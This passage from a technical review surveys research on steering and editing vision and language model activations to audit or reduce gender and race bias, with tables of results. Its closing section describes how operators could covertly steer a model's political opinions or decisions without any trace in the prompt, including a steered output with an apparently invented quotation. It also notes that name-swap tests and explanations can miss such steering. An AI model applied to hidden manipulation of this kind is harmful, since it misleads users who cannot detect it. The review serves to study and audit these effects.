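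| Test | CLIP model | No edit | Projection | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy (higher is better) | Smaller | 61.2% | 60.9% | 70.9% |
| | Larger | 78.0% | 78.5% | 82.4% |
| Gender imbalance, FairFace (lower is better) | Smaller | 0.139 | 0.335 | 0.097 |
| | Larger | 0.114 | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Race imbalance, FairFace | Smaller | 0.237 | 0.313 | 0.231 |
| | Larger | 0.244 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
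| Gender imbalance, CelebA | Smaller | 0.314 | 0.188 | 0.240 |
| | Larger | 0.237 | 0.099 | 0.199 |

SEM clearly did better on worst-group accuracy, which projection hardly changed. The results for image search were mixed. Projection more than doubled the gender imbalance on FairFace with the smaller model but cut it by 70% with the larger one, and it beat SEM on CelebA with both models. SEM was more consistent, though its improvements were often small. The supplement to *SEM* suggests that projection sometimes gains fairness by returning less relevant photos. In searches for a hair colour with the smaller model, 65.9% of the results were correct with projection and 72.8% with SEM, but the two were almost equal with the larger model.

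Guimard and colleagues also tested how well each edit preserves meaning. They compared the edited embedding of "a photo of a female doctor" with the original embedding of "a photo of a doctor", and did the same for the other occupations. The average similarity was 0.878 with SEM and 0.415 with projection. This comparison favours SEM because, in this test alone, the researchers calculated its content scores from the neutral prompt, so SEM's edit used the embedding it was supposed to match. Projection could also have moved all the embeddings by a similar amount, which would lower the score without making doctors harder to tell from nurses.

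Another version of SEM works without anyone naming the bias. It takes the median features over several paraphrases of the query and weakens features that seem irrelevant to the query. On FairFace with the smaller model, this reduced race imbalance from 0.237 to 0.170, but taking the median of CLIP's ordinary embeddings over the same paraphrases, without an SAE, reduced it to 0.143. The SAE version helped more than this simpler method with gender on the smaller model and with blond hair on the larger one.

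Few methods work without a named attribute. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) proposes another such method and notes that a person or a language model usually has to specify what to remove. This matters because projecting a named concept out of CLIP can strengthen the model's reliance on misleading cues that nobody had considered, as Gerych, Parent and colleagues report in *WRING Out The Bias* (2026).

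Replacing individual entries of an embedding has similar problems. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues found that the entries most correlated with an attribute also carry other information. These entries changed from one dataset to another, and replacing them left some of the bias in place. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) instead trained SAEs on faces or captions without attribute labels, then looked for features that respond to social attributes.

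Directions found with labels can be just as entangled. In *No Training Wheels*, Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025) removed difference-in-means directions from image classifiers. In a blond-hair classifier, removing a single well-chosen direction raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 64.8%. They also tried to stop a gender classifier from relying on age, but the two features were hard to separate, as in the face generators. Removing one age direction raised worst-group accuracy from 74.3% to as much as 79.7%, whereas removing a separate age direction at every layer and position cut it to about 51% or less, no better than guessing.

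### Fairness features in PaliGemma 2

Sasse and colleagues steered PaliGemma 2 mostly with bias-topic features. The SAEs were trained on Gemma 2, the language model on which PaliGemma 2 is built, but not on PaliGemma 2's image-related activations.

The best direction to push in also depended on the version of the model. On photos of one person at work, the version that takes small pictures did best with the "gender dynamics and equity" feature pushed down, while the version that takes larger pictures did best with it pushed up. Pushing it up raised the second version's accuracy from 54.6% to 70.9% and shrank the gap between the sexes from −0.89 to −0.03. On photos of two people, the second version did best with the feature pushed down.

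Before steering, PaliGemma 2 was 54.6% accurate, close to the 50% expected from guessing. LLaVA 34B, another model in the study, got 98.7% of the single-person photos right without steering. PaliGemma 2's low accuracy and gap of −0.89 together mean that it chose the male pronoun for nearly everyone. Steering may therefore have disrupted its tendency to give one answer without making its judgement fairer.

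Picking the best settings for each test explains some, but not all, of the gains. There were at least 120 combinations of feature, steering method and strength. The percentages imply a set of 227 single-person photos. If all 120 combinations performed at chance on those photos, the best would score about 58% on average, so 70.9% is well above what chance would produce. But on two-person photos with a misleading hint about gender, the best scores were 55.3% and 53.5%, which chance could easily produce.

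Sasse and colleagues also tried several prompts that asked for fairness, and even the best had no effect. Because the model did so badly on the basic task, this result is weak evidence of how prompting would compare with steering in a more capable model.

### Pointing at people with text

*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses "steering" in a different sense. It studies SteerViT, an image model that takes a phrase such as "the red car" and highlights the matching part of a picture. Six added layers feed the phrase into an otherwise unchanged vision network. Users can scale the layers' influence from 0, where the phrase has no effect, to 1.

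Researchers showed SteerViT grids of four people and gave it phrases that didn't single anyone out. In grids of two women and two men, it picked a woman for "the person" only 15.4% of the time. In grids of four women of different races, it picked the Black woman for "the man" 75.6% of the time. It also picked the Black person more often when given words for criminals than when given words for occupations.

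Weaker steering removed only some of this. The table shows results on artificial pictures of people who differ only in race or gender.

| Steering strength | Extra picks of the Black person for crime words | "The man" picks the Black woman | "The person" picks a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 21.6% | 55.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 points | 49.9% | 74.0% |
| 0.6 | 5.5 points | 64.1% | 47.4% |
| 1 | 9.2 points | 75.6% | 15.4% |
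| Fair value | 0 points | 25% | 50% |

At a strength of 0.6, "the person" picks women and men almost equally often. This alone doesn't show that the model is balanced, because "the man" still picks the Black woman 64% of the time. On real faces, the same setting picks a woman only 37.6% of the time.

Azizi and colleagues traced most of the racial bias to the last two of the six added layers. Switching off the earlier of these two cut the extra picks for crime words from 9.2 points to 0.5, but it also lowered the model's accuracy at finding the right object in general tests from 82.6% to 66.4%.

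Projection failed more strikingly. The researchers took differences between pairs of gender and race words, found the four main directions among them, and projected these out of the phrase's embeddings, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done for single words. SteerViT then almost always pointed at men, and even "the woman" picked a woman only about 5% of the time. The measured stereotypes almost disappeared, but only because SteerViT picked men so consistently. In the Stable Diffusion tests, a related projection method made version 1.4 draw men in over 99% of the pictures that were supposed to show women. Removing gender from a prompt can evidently leave a model with a male default instead of a neutral one.

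Azizi and colleagues also tested whether directing SteerViT's attention elsewhere hides a person's gender or race. They trained linear probes on SteerViT's summaries of photos that each showed a single face.

| Phrase | Probe accuracy, gender | Probe accuracy, race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 60.6% |
| "The face" | 94.4% | 63.9% |
| "The wall" | 78.0% | 43.2% |
| Always guessing the largest group | 52.9% | 19.0% |

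Pointing at the wall made gender and race harder to read, but both remained readable, as gender did in word embeddings after projection. In grids of four faces, pointing at one face raised the accuracy of reading its gender from 63.3% to 83.0%. The labels behind all these figures came from annotators judging appearance or from the prompts used to generate the pictures, not from how people describe themselves.

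Retraining the added layers worked better than any of the simple edits. Azizi and colleagues trained them to spread attention evenly when a phrase gives no visual reason to prefer anyone, and to refuse phrases such as "the criminal". Given "the man", the retrained model picked the Black woman 29.4% of the time, and its general accuracy stayed within a point of the original. But given "the person", it still picked a woman only 39.7% of the time on real faces. With "the face", a phrase left out of the training, the share of women fell from 28.2% to 18.7%.

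## Turning demographic features up to test or change a model's behaviour

Most of the edits described so far were meant to weaken a demographic feature or make it neutral, but some researchers strengthen one. An auditor might do this to test whether a loan decision depends on gender, and a company might do it to fit a chatbot's answers to its users.

### Auditing a model from the inside

The usual test for bias changes something in the prompt, such as an applicant's name, and checks whether the decision changes. It can only find bias triggered by the words the tester chose. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) changes the model's activations while keeping the prompt the same.

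To find a gender direction, they run the model on texts that vary in how feminine or masculine they are. They weight each text's activation by how much more probability the model gives to "female" than to "male", after subtracting the average activation for neutral texts. People choose the texts, but the model's own probabilities replace human labels. The edit at one layer is then

h′ = h − ρu + λku, with ρ = (h − h₀)·u

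where u is the direction, h₀ is the average activation for neutral texts and k sets the scale. The first part is an affine edit that moves the activation to a neutral point. The second pushes it away from there, with λ going from −1 (masculine, or white) to 1 (feminine, or Black) in steps of 0.2. The researchers fit a straight line to the model's answers at these 11 strengths, and its slope is the sensitivity score. A score of 5 means that moving from neutral to the feminine end raises the outcome by about five percentage points.

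The scale k comes from the model's typical response to the texts, so a λ of 1 roughly matches text that the model rates as entirely feminine. This improves on the belligerence experiment with patient notes, where the rule for choosing the strength favoured "Yes" answers.

Cyberey and colleagues tested three general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three specialised ones on four tasks:

- convicting and sentencing a defendant, where the only evidence is something the defendant said, in either African American Language or the standard English of white Americans;
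- rating 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad credit risks;
- Nguyen and Tan's college admissions task;
- answering medical exam questions about a patient.

On admissions and medicine, most models showed little bias with either steering or an ordinary prompt test, so the method doesn't find bias everywhere. The credit results differed. In the table, a negative number means the model predicted bad credit less often for women.

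| Model | Changing the stated gender | Steering | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Finance version of Llama 3 8B | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

Changing "male" to "female" in the profile missed most of Llama's bias and, for the finance model, showed a gap in the opposite direction from steering. To check the steering result, the researchers removed the stated gender and added first names, chosen using US birth records. Names given almost only to girls or almost only to boys produced gaps in the same direction as steering. The ordinary test had therefore failed because of the particular words it swapped.

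The sizes are harder to compare because the steering score covers only the distance from neutral to one end, while the other two columns compare women with men. The agreement also depends on using the most gendered names. Adding slightly less gendered names shrank Llama's gap from −4.26 to −1.26. Steering therefore shows how far gender could move a decision, which may be much further than gender moves it for a typical applicant.

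### What else is in the race direction?

The courtroom results lack such confirmation. The table shows the effect on the conviction rate in percentage points, and positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants.

| Model | Changing the dialect | Stating the race | Steering, dialect direction | Steering, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
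| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul 7B, a legal model | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

When the prompt stated the defendant's race, every model convicted Black defendants less often. Steering towards "Black" made every model convict more often. Cyberey and colleagues point out that their two race directions agree with each other better than the two prompt tests do, and they take this as a sign of reliability. But both directions could have the same flaw. The largest result also depends heavily on which one they used, since Saul's score fell from 19.66 to 4.62 with the second direction. (The two directions came from different layers of that model.)

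The directions probably capture more than race. The first came from pairs of sentences with the same meaning in the two dialects, many of them tweets and their translations, so it probably also captures slang and informality. A model that convicts more people when this direction is turned up might be reacting to how educated or formal the defendant seems, rather than to race itself. That would still be a serious bias and would harm many Black defendants. The second direction came from prompts that people wrote partly as themselves and partly while imagining they belonged to another race, which invites stereotypes.

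The gender direction has a similar problem. It came from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect gender stereotypes and traits. If "feminine" in these sentences also means careful or considerate, turning up the direction could make an applicant look like a safer borrower. The direction does track gender to a large extent, since names that Americans give more often to girls tend to lie further along it, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82.

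To check for off-target effects, the researchers also measured how much of the variation in credit decisions came from each of the other facts in a profile, such as credit history. For the five most important facts, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, whereas adding names changed them by up to 0.07. This is good evidence that steering didn't disrupt the task, but weaker evidence that the direction represents only gender, because an edit that made every applicant look slightly more careful would leave the shares almost unchanged.

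### When a model doesn't notice race

The audit counts any sensitivity to race as a fault. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can also become more biased by failing to detect race.

The study compared two versions of Llama 3 70B. One had only learned to predict text, and the other had also gone through alignment training, which makes a model more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers. In the explicit prompts, the models had to rate how far they agreed that, for instance, "black" is related to "revolver". In the implicit prompts, they had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

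Alignment training reduced biased answers on the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on the implicit prompts, the share of answers that linked "black" with weapons, guilt or unpleasant things rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random matching would give 50%.

Sun and colleagues traced this to the aligned model reading "black" and "white" as colours. When the prompt described the words as colours, the result was about the same, at 93.6%. Replacing the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake lowered it to 38.5%, so the model no longer favoured the stereotype.

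They looked for the same pattern in the activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the activation for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt and inserted it into a new prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They scored the result as the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race". For the aligned model, the score was 0.188 with implicit prompts, 0.189 with prompts openly about colours, and −0.345 with names. For the model without alignment training, the score with implicit prompts was close to zero.

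The researchers suggest that alignment training teaches a model to be careful about race, but that this caution only helps if the model recognises that race is involved. To test this, they recorded the activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and used them to replace the activations for those words in the implicit prompts. In the aligned 8B model, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the link between "black" and weapons fell from 90.0% to 57.5%. Replacing activations in early layers worked best, and replacing them after layer 18 had little or no effect.

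Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, worked better. The researchers trained the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous use of "black" and "white" received an answer about race. Biased answers to the implicit prompts fell from 97.3% to about 42%. Training only the first 20 layers also cut biased answers to the explicit prompts from 61.1% to 11.5% and on part of BBQ from 46.5% to 26.4%. The model failed to give a clear answer in 3.7% of cases, up from 0.7%, and in 16.8% when they trained all the layers.

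The fine-tuning is less clear evidence for their explanation because at least some of the training answers discuss discrimination, such as unequal treatment of Black and white employees. The training could have strengthened features for talk about bias as well as the representation of race. Replacing the activations is a cleaner test, but it removed only a little over half of the bias, measured as the excess over the 50% expected from random matching.

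### Can removing race make a model less fair?

Removing a model's representation of race helps if the model uses it only to discriminate. But suppose the word "black" pushes an answer two units towards "guilty" even when the model reads it as a colour, and recognising race pushes the answer two units back. Removing the representation would then leave the stereotype uncorrected, creating a bias of two units where there had been none.

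People who favour removal can fairly reply that the aligned model showed no anti-Black bias when the prompt used names, which are closer to what a job application contains. They can also question whether linking the colour black with guilt is racial bias, since English has many negative expressions involving the colour. Sun and colleagues count any association that someone could plausibly interpret as racial. They tested only Llama 3 models, mostly on word matching, and warn that strengthening race could have side effects elsewhere.

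Relying on a model's caution is also risky. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, models that could infer race from names still discriminated despite instructions not to. Moving race to a neutral midpoint removed most of the gap, which suggests that the decision depended on the representation of race itself. In the word-matching test, the stereotype seems to arise through the words' meanings as colours, so removing race probably wouldn't help. I expect the better edit to depend on how the bias reaches the answer. Trying both edits on one model with both tasks would test this.

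### A chatbot's model of its user

A chatbot also forms an internal representation of its user, which affects its answers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a tool that shows users part of this representation and lets them change it. The tool works with Llama 2 Chat 13B and covers age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

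The researchers had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users and trained linear probes to predict each user's attributes. They then changed what the chatbot assumed about a user by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in ten layers. They tested this on 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 matched pairs of answers to the right kinds of user in 93% to 100% of cases. This shows that the edit works, but stereotyped answers would pass the test especially easily.

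Some of the changes were harmful. The chatbot at first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the user was set to low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A participant in the user study asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives and got eight days after making the same change.

In the study, 19 people tried the tool, most of them students or researchers. After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings, and three got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Some were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them, though one said she would rather see and adjust the guesses than have them stay invisible.

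Models' guesses about users' demographics often come from stereotypes. In an example from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user mentions enjoying the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model fills in "Male" in a biographical summary. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied this in three models, using 14,000 scripted conversations. When users discussed stereotypically Asian topics without stating their race, a probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. Stereotypes could also override what users had said about themselves. Llama 3.1 8B represented some users as the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

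Steering evidently replaced an assumption about a user more easily than it removed one. Steering towards the group that a user had stated worked well. By the end of the conversation, the models ranked that group as the most likely in over 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. But when users hadn't stated a group, steering towards "no information" generally failed, and the models' advice and stories mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before.

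Changing one of a model's assumptions about a user can also change others. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compresses what a model assumes about its user into 128 numbers, using the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions instead of human labels. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with these numbers changed the targeted assumption 78% of the time, compared with 21% for an ordinary difference in means and 13% for a random direction. But it also changed the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average. Someone who corrects their gender on a dashboard might also change the education or income that the chatbot assumes.

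Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on explicit statements about users don't transfer well to real conversations. On Llama, their accuracy score fell from 0.99 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect. A dashboard built on such probes could display guesses that have little to do with the model's assumptions.

### Answering as a demographic group

Researchers can also make a model answer as a member of a group, usually to simulate an opinion survey, rather than change its representation of the user. Describing the person in the prompt can produce very inaccurate results. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that simulated people matched the direction of a real difference between groups in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. On one environmental question, support was lowest among simulated people aged 60 and over, at 32%, while 53% of real people that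 age were in favour.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, combine prompting with steering. They ask a model to answer questions in the role of, for example, a married person. They average the resulting activations and subtract the average over all marital statuses to get a vector for being married. They add such vectors for several attributes, along with random noise so that members of a group don't all answer alike.

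They tested the method by simulating 100 people from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of opinions. The table gives the KL divergence between the simulated and real answers, where lower is better.

| Model | No persona | Persona prompt | Full method | Without demographic vectors | Without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.39 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.40 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
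| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.29 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The full method came much closer to the real answers than persona prompts did, and the demographic vectors contributed more than the noise. But the scores seem to compare the combined answers of all 100 people. If every real woman answered "yes" to a question and every real man "no", a simulation that swapped their answers would still get a perfect score. The method therefore makes the overall mix of opinions more realistic, but we can't conclude that its simulated women answer like real women. The vectors come from the model's role-play, so they may well contain its stereotypes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and advise against using the method for real decisions.

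Even an accurate picture of a group reveals little about any one member. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) instead steers Llama 3 8B with a vector computed from a person's own survey answers. For British and American participants in the World Values Survey, this predicted their other answers 2.6 percentage points more accurately than putting all the known answers in the prompt. The main steering direction corresponded to a recognisable range of values, and people's simulated positions along it correlated at 0.73 with their real ones. This is better evidence of a match with real people, and the method doesn't require guessing a person's views from their race or gender.

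### Steering without a trace in the prompt

The same techniques can be misused, because anyone who can edit a model's activations can shift its decisions or opinions without changing the prompt. In the credit audit, the applicants' profiles did not include gender, but steering still changed their ratings.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, shows how this could work with political opinions. She found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of the US Congress, then steered the model along it on 150 prompts. Given the prompt "Medicare for All would", the model praised universal coverage when steered toward the Democratic side. When steered toward the Republican side, it wrote "a nightmare for taxpayers" and added an apparently invented quotation from a real Republican congressman. A reader would have no reason to suspect steering and might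 take the quotation as evidence.

The control was imprecise. Steering the model to the political right on a prompt about repealing Obamacare still produced arguments against repeal. Removing the direction didn't guarantee neutral answers either, since the output then described Medicare for All as a step back for patient care. Someone who steers a model covertly could therefore cause effects they didn't intend.

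People who use a chatbot through a company's website normally can't edit its activations, so the risk comes mainly from those who run the model. Asking the model to explain its answers may not reveal steering, since the reasoning in the hiring study showed no sign of the models' bias. Tests that swap names can miss steering too, because an edit that shifts every applicant by the same amount may leave no gap between groups. Comparing the system's answers with those of an unedited copy on the same prompts is a more direct check, but it requires access to both.
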